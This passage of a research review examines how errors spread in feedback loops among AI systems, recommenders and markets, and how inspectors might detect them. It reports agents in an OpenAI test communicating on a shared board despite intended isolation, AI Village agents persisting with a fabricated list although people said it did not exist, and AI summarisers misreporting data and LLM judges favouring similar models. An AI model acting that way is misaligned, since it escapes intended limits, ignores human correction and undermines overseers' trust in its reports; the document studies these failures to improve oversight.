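Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through a third-party website over about a year. They extracted the concepts in people's messages, arranged them in a tree of related ideas, and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts were in the tree. Their main analysis used the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

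Diversity on these subjects fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. The trend turned downwards at all three of the website's switches to a new model version that the researchers could test, and these turns were statistically significant on the main measure.

A further test followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for each person's identity, language and other factors. Diversity was lower after version changes on all six measures, but the difference was significant on only two, neither of which was the main measure.

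Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and acknowledge that they don't know why diversity dropped. A new version might attract more messages about certain tasks because it is better at them, whether or not its developers trained it on users' earlier views. Comparing updates that included new user data with updates that didn't would help separate these explanations. The data cover which subjects people raised but not what they believed about them, so they can't show that anyone came to hold a false belief. Agents can also converge in conversation without any retraining.

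### Whose beliefs the AI learns from

Acemoglu and colleagues ask a different question, which is whether an AI system that learns from a population's beliefs helps the population pool what it knows. They start from the DeGroot model of repeated averaging, in which each person begins with one private signal. The AI then joins the network and updates its output by the rule

new output = ρ × old output + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of people's current beliefs

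A low ρ means the AI updates quickly. In each round, people also mix the AI's output into their averages. Everyone eventually agrees, and the researchers measure how far this consensus is from the plain average of the original signals, which is the best available estimate.

The analysis focuses on a population with a majority and a minority, each of which talks mostly within its own group. If the majority is twice as large as the minority, it holds two thirds of the information. If links within a group are also five times as likely as links between groups, then without AI the majority's signals get 76% of the weight in the consensus, when they should get 67%.

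An AI could offset this by learning more from the minority, but the right adjustment depends on how divided the population is and how much each group relies on the AI. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that designers know neither exactly. They prove that if the AI updates faster than a threshold, practically no choice of training weights improves the consensus across the whole range of possible populations. If it updates more slowly, some choices do. A fast AI closely follows current beliefs, which already overweight the majority and include the AI's earlier output, so it passes these distortions back to the population.

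The theorem is about reliability under uncertainty. It does not show that fast updating always does harm, and a fast AI could still help in a population whose structure its designers knew. The possible populations the theorem covers include some very divided ones, and their reliance on AI varies from almost none to almost total.

When the majority is twice the size of the minority, an AI that gives the majority more than 80% of the training weight always makes the consensus worse. At least when people rely on the AI only lightly, giving the minority extra weight helps only at intermediate levels of division between the groups. With less division, the extra weight overcorrects, and with more, the groups exchange too little information to limit the AI's influence.

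Acemoglu and colleagues recommend separate AI systems for separate topics, each learning only from the group that has first-hand information. In their model, such systems improve the consensus on every topic, and replacing them with a single global system worsens the consensus on at least one. The model's assumptions strongly favour this result, because people who know nothing about a topic start with a belief of zero and still influence others, so a system does better by ignoring them. A real designer would first have to find out which group is well informed.

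### When errors grow from round to round

The consensus in Acemoglu and colleagues' model can be wrong, but it always stays within the range of the original signals. Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, study whether errors can keep growing. They track the average distance from the truth in society's beliefs and in the AI's output. Four quantities determine whether errors shrink:

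- α, how much errors grow or shrink as people share them;
- δ, the share of error that people remove by checking or forgetting;
- μ, the share of people's information that comes from AI;
- κ, the share of the AI's error that a regulator filters out before it reaches people.

Errors die out if

(1 − δ) × [(1 − μ) × α + μ × (1 − κ)] < 1

Suppose sharing multiplies errors by 1.3, people remove 10% of them, and 40% of information comes from AI. Without a filter, the left side is 0.9 × (0.78 + 0.4), or about 1.06, so errors grow. Filtering out slightly more than 17% of the AI's error stops the growth. Errors also stop growing without a filter if people remove 20% of them, which lowers the left side to 0.94.

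This condition does not depend on the speed of retraining. Slower retraining changes how fast errors grow or shrink, but not whether they grow. By contrast, in Acemoglu and colleagues' result, slow updating can help designers choose weights that preserve more of the original information.

The condition also conflicts with Bos and Bosi's description of AI use as a source of instability. In the example, a society with no AI would multiply its errors by 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17 in each round, compared with 1.06 with AI. For any values, errors can grow with AI only if they would have grown without it, because the expression in square brackets is a weighted average of α and 1 − κ, and 1 − κ is never more than 1. In such a society, more reliance on AI slows the growth, because the AI in this model averages the errors it learns and never magnifies them. The simulated authority in Qiu and colleagues' experiment,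 however, moved opinions towards an extreme instead of only averaging them. In a model that included such a push, AI could destabilise a society that would otherwise have corrected its errors.

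## Why people who inspect these systems miss the loop

Bos and Bosi's model assumes that somebody can tell which outputs are wrong, because it includes a regulator that filters out part of the AI's error. People who inspect real groups of AI systems have to work out which outputs are wrong from code, logs and messages. These records can be complete and accurate without revealing a belief loop.

### Opaque components and opaque loops

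An *opaque component* is a system whose internal workings people cannot read. A language model is one, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers with no obvious individual meaning. An *opaque loop* is one that people cannot see even though they can read each of its parts.

The selling program of 2010 was easy to read. Its rule was to sell 9% of the last minute's volume, and an inspector would have found no fault in it, because the loop ran through other firms' programs. The trading agents that learned from a table of estimates were just as easy to read. In the example with invented results, an inspector would see estimates of $17.15 for the large order and $18 for the small one, and would see the agent correctly choose the higher figure. The table would not show that $17.15 is wrong or that the agent has stopped testing it.

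Better tools for explaining a model's internal workings would not reveal that a document it relied on came from a second model that had read the first model's earlier answer. They might explain harmful errors that involve no loop, such as a language model misreading an invoice.

A loop is harder to see when it crosses company boundaries. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent from shared platforms and the open internet. An organisation that governs every agent can at least collect all the records. On shared platforms and the open internet, each organisation may hold records of only its own part of the loop. Reid and colleagues warn that failures can arise between agents where no single organisation's controls apply.

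### Each step looks reasonable

In the Project Bindweed trial, an agent accepted the false claim once a second source appeared. A reviewer who read this decision would probably approve of it. To find the mistake, the reviewer would have to check who wrote the second article and what that writer had read, and that information is in a different agent's record from an earlier round.

Comparing each step with the one before can even reassure a reviewer. In the drift example where outside evidence had a weight of 0.05, the estimate moves by 95 cents in the first round, 60 cents in the tenth and 8 cents in the fiftieth. A reviewer who tracked these changes would correctly conclude that the group was settling on an answer, but that answer is wrong by about $17.50.

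### New words can hide narrowing content

Repetition is an obvious warning sign, but a group can keep repeating the same ideas in different words. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents, usually three at a time, talk to one another without a set topic, task or outside information. They tested ten models under 73 sets of conditions, in runs of 200 to 1,000 rounds.

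To compare meanings, they used a model that turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar content get similar lists. The distance between two passages is 0 if their lists point in the same direction and grows as those directions diverge.

In the fifteen longest runs, new words kept appearing to the end, but the content moved away from its starting point early and then levelled off. The last 500 rounds were on average only 0.19 from the first ten rounds. In a separate comparison, Reddit users discussing the same topics ranged 0.14 further on this scale than the models did over the same amount of text. Independent runs also stayed fairly close to one another.

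Wording and meaning diverged most clearly when the output was made more random. When the temperature was raised from 0 to 2, the vocabulary of one model, Phi-4, grew to about 36 times its size, while its average distance in meaning from the start fell from 0.15 to 0.02. This is probably because text that random is mostly gibberish, and stretches of gibberish resemble each other.

Kong and colleagues tried thirteen kinds of intervention, including mixing models from different families, changing the number of agents, removing their memory and inserting random material every 30 rounds. None reliably widened the range of meanings within a run. Training a model to produce more diverse output made separate runs differ more, but only because each run ended up repeating its own nonsense. Most conditions had three runs per model, so the experiments could have missed a modest benefit.

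Vocabulary size can mislead an inspector. When a single model continued from its own text, its vocabulary stayed small, which correctly showed that little new was happening. With several agents, the vocabulary grew and hid the narrowing of the discussion. The researchers could see the narrowing only by comparing late rounds with the start of the same run, with other runs or with human discussions.

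The experiment measured variety, not truth. The agents had no set topic, so there was no right answer. A single model's content levelled off in much the same way, so exchange between agents may not be the cause.

### Agreement looks like confirmation

An inspector who sees several systems agree may take this as evidence that their answer is right. The evidence is weak if the systems have influenced one another, or if they tend to make the same mistakes independently, as language models often do.

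*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but accurate models from different companies also shared many errors. Two models with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

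Random choice is an easy baseline for agreement to exceed, because some wrong options tempt any reader, including a person. That doesn't make the agreement any more reliable. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote didn't show which one.

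Researchers can turn shared errors into an effective sample size. The hub example assumed independent errors and unequal weights. Here the weights are equal but the errors are correlated. If *n* models have an average error correlation of ρ, then

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

The correlation, ρ, is 0 if the models err independently and 1 if they always err on the same items. The result cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many models join.

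*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applied this formula to *judges*, which are language models that evaluate other models' output. These judges chose the better of two responses. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) used the same measure for another panel of judges, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) used it for models making rough numerical estimates.

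| Source | Models | Answers combined | Error correlation | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Five small open models, each with two sets of instructions | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | Nine judges | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | Small models | 30 | 0.59 | 1.65 |

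In the nine-judge panel, all nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, or 51 cases. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one.

The three leading models in the second row come from different companies, and each was right on 91% to 93% of comparisons. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. Two independent judges that are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong on about 0.6% of comparisons. At 7.7 times that rate, both are wrong on about 5%, so when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time.

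Some of this overlap may come from errors in the answer key, since a wrong entry makes every accurate judge appear to make the same mistake. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random errors to the key barely changed the correlation among the ten small judges. But those judges were already wrong on more than a third of comparisons, and key errors would affect the correlation more among judges that are wrong on only 8%.

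Agreement among good judges is still useful. The majority of the three leading models was right on 93.3% of comparisons, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of eleven with an effective sample size of 3.8. But an analyst who treats three votes as three independent pieces of evidence is double counting. Hossain and colleagues drew repeated samples of comparisons for the ten small judges and tested for a difference between two sets of responses. In up to 28% of samples, a test that counted every vote separately found a significant difference where a test that counted each comparison once did not.

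### The records leave out the comparison

Logs of connected systems do not show what each system would have concluded on its own. Without that baseline, an inspector cannot tell how much of their agreement came from the exchange. In Hashemi and colleagues' song market, every choice was recorded, but the herding was visible only by comparison with the world where counts were hidden. Testing a recommender's accuracy on logged clicks, as is usual, cannot replace the baseline, because that accuracy can rise as the error grows.

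Without a baseline, an inspector can also blame a false belief on a loop that has little effect. When Yu and colleagues stopped the honest agents in their simulated web from publishing, acceptance of the false claim barely fell in the test with Qwen3-8B. Yet someone who read those agents' articles would naturally conclude that the agents were sustaining the claim among themselves.

### Too much to read

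An investigation in August 2026, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), shows how hard it is to read the records of a large group of agents. The agents, which OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks, had begun to exchange messages in July, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

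About 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts and spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or word fragments). One million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, and a person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about six days to read that many.

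Individual messages were also hard to understand out of context. The investigators at first thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing on the board, was a stage in a large project. On their third visit they learned that it was an agent's name.

Many of the agents shared a mistaken belief about how OpenAI would grade them. They had read a paper describing the test and expected an automated grader to read their transcripts and check whether they had solved each task in the intended way. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI never ran this check.

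The board helped spread this belief, as when one agent told a newcomer how strict the grading was. But agents that read the same paper could have reached the same conclusion separately, so this alone is not evidence of a belief loop. To study the belief itself, someone would need to check whether agents that never used the board held it as often and as firmly. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, and most apparently never used the board. The investigators, however, wanted to know what happened on the board, so most of their transcripts came from a search for agents that had used it.

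### AI readers may share the errors

Wijk and colleagues could not read all the records, so they relied on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much for the investigators to check in full. One agent left out a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators did not notice some of these errors for some time.

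They also found that GPT-5.6 Sol would often "uncritically adopt the perspective" of the agent it was reading about. An AI reader with this habit could easily report a group's shared assumption as fact. If it had summarised the agents' discussions of grading this way, a person reading the summary would have been told that OpenAI checked the transcripts. Some of the agents under investigation also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so they may have shared the reader's blind spots.

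Studies of AI judges suggest this concern is realistic. Kim and colleagues point out that a model grading answers from its own knowledge will mark a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same one. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges grade 39 models on difficult questions without an answer key. Each judge tended to give higher scores to models whose answers on a multiple-choice version were more similar to its own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Similar models were often more accurate, which explains part of this, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and the small Qwen model scored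 41%.

Familiar wording may add to this effect. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared how judges from four model families rated responses from the same family. In every case, the judge from that family gave the responses more support than the other judges did, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, although no judge rated its own text. Text from a judge's own family was also about twice as predictable to it, per token. Accounting for this predictability reduced the measured preference by 61%, which suggests that familiarity plays a part but does not prove it.

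If a judge favours an answer because of its wording, hiding the writer's name should make little difference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, hiding the name removed only about 8% of judges' bias towards their own answers.

AI judges do not always prefer their own output. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) had ten models judge sets of story requirements, which carry no writing style. When judges did not know who had selected a set, their preference for their own selections disappeared, though labelling a set as the judge's own was enough to raise its score. In a small test, *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found no consistent preference by GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 judges for their own model families. An agent's transcript is full of its own wording, so the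 results on familiar text are probably more relevant here. None of these experiments tested whether a model could find a belief loop in long records, so they don't show how often an AI reader would miss one.

### Whether readable text solves the problem

Language-model agents should be easier to inspect than trading programs because they leave text. An order to sell 900 contracts comes with no explanation, whereas the agent in the Bindweed trial wrote that it had two independent sources. Inspectors can search for such phrases and trace the sources. They can also rerun a step with the same model and material, but without its neighbours' messages, to see whether it reaches the same conclusion.

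The July records support the first part of this argument. Once Wijk and colleagues had a fuller set of transcripts, they could trace almost any message on the board to the agent that wrote it. They could also estimate when most actions happened, although the transcripts lacked times for individual actions. When they hid known times and estimated them again, the typical error was about 12 seconds. Authorship and order are much of what an inspector needs to trace a claim around a loop.

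Replay was harder because about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated after the incident, so the investigators could not query it. Even if they could have, replaying one step would show only the immediate effect of removing a message. An agent that had never seen the board might have searched for different things from the start, and finding out would require running the whole group again.

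The laboratory cases suggest that a missing comparison is a greater obstacle to detecting a loop than unreadable content. Hashemi and colleagues used a comparison to measure herding without looking inside any model. Dou and colleagues' trading agents had fully readable tables, but it took a comparison with a forced order to show that a more profitable choice had been available all along.

Content matters more for explaining how a loop works. The written reasons in the Bindweed trial pointed directly to double counting, which the song market's yes-or-no answers could not do. These reasons are useful clues, but an agent's stated reason may not be what determined its answer.

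Comparing a group with an independent baseline also misses any mistake that the models make both alone and together, because the group then matches the baseline. Measurements of shared errors show that this gap is large. The comparison could have missed the agents' mistaken belief about grading. If agents outside the board had drawn the same conclusion from the paper, only outside evidence about how OpenAI had set up the test could have exposed the mistake.

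## Methods proposed for detecting belief loops

Researchers often cannot obtain an independent baseline. For example, they cannot rerun a stock market with its traders kept apart. They have therefore proposed searching existing records for traces of a loop, or changing one part of a running system and observing the result.

### The branching ratio

A *Hawkes process* is a model of events that make further events more likely, such as trades that prompt other trades. The expected rate of events at time *t* is

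λ(*t*) = μ + Σ *h*(*t* − *t*ᵢ)

where the sum covers every earlier event, at times *t*ᵢ. The background rate μ represents outside causes such as news. The function *h* is the extra rate due to an earlier event, which fades as time passes. The total area under *h* is the *branching ratio*, *n*, which is the average number of further events that each event triggers directly.

Suppose outside causes produce 12 price changes a minute and *n* is 0.8. Each outside change triggers 0.8 more on average, those trigger another 0.64, and so on, for a total of 4. The market then has 60 price changes a minute, and 80% of them are reactions to earlier ones. The multiplier is 1 / (1 − *n*), the same form as for the selling program of 2010. If *n* is above 1, a single event can set off a chain that never ends.

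Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, estimated the ratio for E-mini futures between January 1998 and August 2010. They used about 24 million changes in the mid-price, which is halfway between the best buying and selling prices. They divided each day into windows of 10 to 30 minutes and assumed that, within a window, the background rate was constant and the effect of each event faded exponentially. They found the values of μ, *n* and the speed of fading that made the observed times of the events most probable.

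They estimated that outside information caused 70% of price changes in 1998 but less than 30% from 2007 on. The branching ratio therefore rose from 0.3 to more than 0.7, and the multiplier from 1.4 to more than 3.3. Their data gave times only to the nearest second, so they assigned events random times within each second. At the peak of the 2010 flash crash, the mid-price changed 194 times in one second, and random times can't show which of those changes triggered which.

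Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, disputed the rise. They argued that the effect of an event fades much more slowly than an exponential curve, so some reactions come long after the window ends. The exponential fit counts these late reactions as caused by news, which makes *n* too low. As trading became faster, more reactions fell inside the window and the estimate rose. When Hardiman and colleagues simulated data with a ratio of 1 throughout, the exponential method gave a lower ratio that increased over time. Their own estimate for the E-mini was close to 1 for the whole period.

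*Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process* (2014) supported the higher figure with a simpler formula, which needs only the number of events in each of many long windows:

*n* ≈ 1 − √(mean / variance)

If the windows contain 100 events on average with a variance of 2,500, *n* is about 0.8. But long windows cause a different error. Suppose no event triggers any other, and outside events average 60 in half the windows and 140 in the other half. The mean is still 100 and the variance is about 1,700, so the formula gives 0.76 when the true ratio is zero.

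Filimonov and Sornette raised this kind of objection in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013). *Hawkes process model with a time-dependent background rate* (2017) later confirmed that it matters in practice by comparing models that differed in how freely the background rate could change. In two trading sessions with large changes in the background, the estimated ratio was 0.89 and 0.84 under a less flexible model, but 0.54 and 0.47 under the most flexible one. In the first session, this lowers the multiplier from about 9 to about 2. Short windows miss slow reactions and long ones count changes in the news as reactions, so an estimate is hard to interpret without knowing the assumptions behind it.

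The branching ratio can be calculated from the times of events alone, without access to any trader's program or identity. It measures how much activity is triggered by earlier activity, but not whether anyone is mistaken. Filimonov and Sornette note that the same clustering can come from herding or from a trader who splits one large order into many small ones. Their model also leaves out the size and direction of price changes. A high ratio can show that a market is sensitive to its own activity, but an analyst would still need outside evidence about value to show that the price is wrong.

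According to the review *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015), Filimonov and Sornette also used the method to study the sudden price falls of April and May 2010 after they had happened. To serve as a live warning, the estimate would have to rise early enough for people to act on it, and the rise could not be merely a response to important news.

### Causal tests in recommenders

A platform controls what it shows, so it can run experiments that a market regulator can't. The simplest one withholds recommendations from a randomly chosen group of users, who might see a list in random order instead. Any lasting difference in what the two groups consume is an effect of the recommendations. Good recommendations also change what people consume, so this difference doesn't prove an error. The platform must retrain the recommender separately on each group's clicks, or clicks from the group without recommendations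 will supply outside evidence that weakens the loop.

*Randomised exposure* tests the system's estimates more directly, by comparing its predictions with clicks on randomly shown items. The number of random displays needed depends on how small an error the platform wants to find. In the earlier example, users clicked on item A 20% of the times they saw it and on item B 22%. With 500 random displays of each, item A would come out ahead by chance about 22% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the platform needs about 6,500 random displays of each item. A platform with thousands of items can't do this for every pair, so it has to test a sample or look for larger errors.

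If the platform recorded the probability of showing each item, it can also correct its existing log by dividing each item's clicks by that probability. In the example with 5% exploration, A had 95% of the displays and about 190 clicks per round, while B had 5% and about 11 clicks. Dividing gives 200 for A and 220 for B, which is the right ratio. The correction is noisy because each click on B counts as 20. With 8 clicks instead of 11, B would score only 160 and seem worse than A. The correction doesn't work for items that the system never shows, because they have no clicks.

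Krauth's method, causal adjustment for feedback loops, corrects for the influence of a recommender's earlier predictions on the ratings it later learns from. He tested it only in simulations, training recommenders on responses to their own recommendations, on the same kind of data with the adjustment, and on randomly chosen pairs of users and items. The random condition shows how well a recommender could do without the loop. He measured accuracy and, like Chaney and colleagues, excess sameness relative to an ideal recommender. He also compared the adjustment with several earlier corrections, including one that gives less weight to popular items.

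In *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2016), Sinha, Gleich and Ramani tried to estimate the ratings people would have given without a recommender, using a single snapshot of users' ratings and no records of past recommendations. This requires assumptions about how the recommender works and how users respond to it. The method is useful to outside researchers, who rarely have a platform's display logs, but a wrong assumption about the recommender could produce errors that look like real preferences. A platform that has the logs should prefer random exposure, which needs fewer assumptions.

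### The martingale test

A rational agent's confidence in a claim is a *martingale*, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value. The agent may expect to change its mind, but it can't expect to become more confident on average, because then it should already be more confident now.

Suppose an agent is 75% confident of a claim and is about to receive an independent report that is right 75% of the time. The report will support the claim with probability 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 62.5%, and the agent's confidence will then rise to 90%. If the report contradicts the claim, the agent's confidence will fall to 50%. The agent's expected confidence after the report is therefore 0.625 × 90% + 0.375 × 50% = 75%, the same as before.

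To run the test, a researcher records beliefs about many questions at two points in time and fits the line

change in belief = *c* + *m* × present belief

For rational agents, both *c* and *m* should be close to zero. If *m* is positive, agents tend to become surer of what they already think.

Suppose a group assigns a probability of 75% to half its claims and 25% to the rest, and each agent mistakes an echo of its own view for a new report. The claims at 75% rise to 90%, and those at 25% fall to 10%. The changes, +0.15 and −0.15, differ by 0.3, and the starting beliefs differ by 0.5, so *m* is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. An observer can calculate this without knowing which claims are true or reading the agents' messages.

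*Martingale Score* (2025) applied this test to language models' reasoning about forecasts, value-laden questions and reviews of academic papers. The slope was often positive, a pattern the paper calls belief entrenchment. Where the right answers were known, the score also predicted accuracy, which makes the test promising for questions whose answers aren't yet known. But a positive slope doesn't show that an exchange between systems caused the entrenchment, since a single model can also become more confident by reasoning alone. To tell whether the exchange contributed, a researcher would have to repeat the test on the same agents in isolation.

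A group can pass the test and still be wrong, most simply when its beliefs have stopped changing. A test on the last five rounds of Yu and colleagues' simulated web, when acceptance of the false claims barely changed, would probably have found nothing. Information cascades can also pass, because a rational observer's odds stay at 4 to 1 after the first two adoptions, but about one in five such cascades is wrong.

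A researcher who looks only at the slope, *m*, can also miss a steady push in one direction. In the drift example where outside evidence had a weight of 0.05, the error changes each round by 0.95 − 0.05 × present error, in dollars. The slope is slightly negative, and the push appears only in the constant term.

Noise in the measurements makes *m* too low. If an agent states too high a figure the first time, its next answer will probably be lower even if its belief hasn't changed. For beliefs with a standard deviation of 0.25 and random measurement errors of 0.10, this effect alone gives a slope of about −0.14, enough to hide mild entrenchment. Asking each question several times reduces the problem but takes more computation. The test also needs numerical beliefs, which are easy to request from a language model but may not exist in a trading program that only places orders.

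### Tracing claims to their roots

Provenance records address double counting directly. Reid and colleagues give an example from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 model invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name, and other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. If the file had had a tag naming its creator and the evidence behind it, the agents could have distinguished it from a real list.

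Tracing works the same way for a larger set of messages. Suppose agent F must decide whether a supplier has stopped making a part. F starts at even odds and receives five messages saying that the supplier has stopped.

| Message from | What the writer relied on | Root |
|---|---|---|
| A | The supplier's public notice | Notice |
| B | A's message | Notice |
| C | A's and B's messages | Notice |
| D | A guess that F posted yesterday | F itself |
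| E | A phone call to the factory | Phone call |

If F treats each message as an independent report with a likelihood ratio of 3, it reaches odds of 243 to 1, or 99.6%. But the messages trace back to only two outside sources, which justify odds of 9 to 1, or 90%. D's message forms a belief loop because it traces back to F itself, so it adds no evidence.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, propose software that performs this kind of check before an agent stores a belief. For each belief, it keeps a record of its strength, its uncertainty, the evidence for it, the reliability of the sources, and how vulnerable it is to manipulation. An update then goes through three stages:

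1. **Propose.** A language model extracts the claim and its evidence from an incoming message and suggests a change in the belief.
2. **Verify.** The software traces the evidence to its roots, using document identifiers, senders, times and digital signatures. Sources with the same root count as dependent. If the records are missing or conflict, an important update has to wait for further checks.
3. **Commit.** The software accepts the change, reduces it, holds it back or rejects it, and logs the reasons.

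The software limits the size of a change to

η × *Q* × (1 − *u*) × (1 − *r*)

where *Q* is the overall quality of the evidence, *u* is the uncertainty about the claim, *r* is the risk that the message is manipulative, and η sets the scale. With η at 0.5 and *u* at 0.25, strong evidence (*Q* = 0.8) without signs of manipulation allows a change of up to 0.3. Weak evidence (*Q* = 0.2) in a suspicious message (*r* = 0.5) allows less than 0.04. The software also compares the total change over time with the total evidence, so an attacker can't get round the limit with many small steps.

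The limit in this formula becomes smaller as uncertainty grows, which is hard to justify because new evidence should usually matter most to an agent that is unsure. The limit also applies in both directions, so a correction whose sources are hard to verify may change a false belief too slowly.

Li and colleagues tested a prototype on an agent running on GPT-4o-mini over four rounds. The 240 attacks included repeated persuasion from one root, several sources with related roots, and gradual changes of meaning by a trusted source. The table shows how many unsafe updates each version stored and how many of 219 harmless updates it wrongly blocked.

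| Version | Unsafe updates stored | Harmless updates blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 74 of 240 | 0 of 219 |
| List of approved roots | 24 of 240 | 0 of 219 |
| Trained provenance classifier | 20 of 240 | 10 of 219 |
| Full system | 0 of 240 | 0 of 219 |
| Full system without the root and total-change checks | 74 of 240 | 0 of 219 |

In the last row, the system without these two checks did no better than the agent alone, so its other parts contributed nothing measurable on their own. Li and colleagues removed both checks together, so the result doesn't show how much tracing roots achieved by itself. The attacks also closely matched what the checks are designed to detect. Forged records and a corrupted registry of sources remain untested, and both are likely if attackers know that agents rely on such records.

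In a separate test on deceptive requests, a strict threshold let through 1.8% of unsafe responses and blocked 18.7% of harmless ones, while a looser threshold let through 6.7% and blocked 3.0%. Because each case had a single source, the test measures this trade-off but not the ability to detect loops.

Even with accurate records, the notice and the phone call in the example could be counted as two roots when both rest on the same faulty database. Counting C's message as a mere copy could discard evidence, because C might have seen something in the notice that A missed. Records are also unlikely to survive when text is used to train a model. A language model that learned the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" can't identify the phrase's source document.

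### A reproduction number for false claims

Epidemiologists use the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, to tell whether an outbreak will grow. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) applies the idea to *hallucinations*, which are false and unsupported claims by a language model. The resulting measure is similar to the branching ratio, but it counts false claims instead of price changes.

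In the model, an agent is more likely to adopt a claim if the source sounds confident and has a prominent position in the network, and less likely if the two agents' answers differ a lot in meaning. These probabilities form a table of influence, *P*. If *H* lists the share of false claims in each agent's output, then

*H* in the next round = *P* × *H* now + new errors

Jamshidi adds up the influences on each agent and averages the totals to get the reproduction number. False claims should die out if this number is below 1 and multiply if it is above 1.

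This average can hide a loop in a small part of the network. Suppose three of six agents exchange messages, and each adopts a false claim from each of the other two with probability 0.6, so the influences on each add up to 1.2. The other three agents exchange no messages, so their totals are zero. The average over all six is 0.6, which suggests that false claims will fade, but among the three connected agents they grow by 20% a round. Jamshidi's model also includes a better measure for such cases, the largest eigenvalue of *P*, which is 1.2 here.

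The experiments used six agents running on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. They answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds, with each agent reading its neighbours' previous answers. Jamshidi then added a defence with three parts. It gives less weight to agents that have made more false claims, checks claims against external evidence, and shuts out any agent whose share of false claims passes a threshold. These are the results under attack, with a single agent for comparison:

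| System | False claims | Accuracy | Growth in false claims over five rounds | Reproduction number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 13.1% | 79.1% | None | Not applicable |
| Six agents, no defence | 11.8% | 81.2% | 34% | 1.08 |
| Six agents, full defence | 7.2% | 86.7% | 8% | 0.81 |

Without an attack, the share of false claims stayed close to its starting level even with no defence. The experiments therefore show that a group can amplify errors that an attacker plants, but they do not show that ordinary discussion among these models amplifies errors. Under attack, the reproduction number also depended on how the agents were connected. It was 0.86 when they formed a ring and 1.21 when a few hubs had most of the links.

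Most of the benefit seems to come from checking claims against outside evidence, which alone reduced the share of false claims to 8.9%, compared with 9.7% for trust weights alone and 10.4% for shutting agents out. The defence therefore depends on the checker. In a sample of 1,000 claims, its verdicts matched human judgments 92.7% of the time. When Jamshidi made 30% of its verdicts wrong at random, the share of false claims rose to 11.9%, about the same as with no defence. The share also stayed highest, at just over 9%, when an attacker had biased the checker towards accepting false claims. A checker that tends to make the same mistakes as the agents could have a similar effect without any attacker.

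Six agents without the defence cost about six times as much to run as one, and the defence added another 17%. A stricter threshold reduced false claims further, to 6.1%, but it excluded almost two of the six agents on average and lowered accuracy.

The exact figures warrant caution. With the defence, false claims still grew by 8% although the reproduction number was below 1. New errors might explain this, but then the reproduction number alone does not predict whether the total will rise. The paper also gives two rates of false claims without an attack, 0.6% and 1.8%. It reports 31,608 agent outputs in total, but six agents answering every question for five rounds would produce 39,510 in a single run, and the paper says each setting had 100 runs. The ranking of the defences is plausible but needs independent replication.

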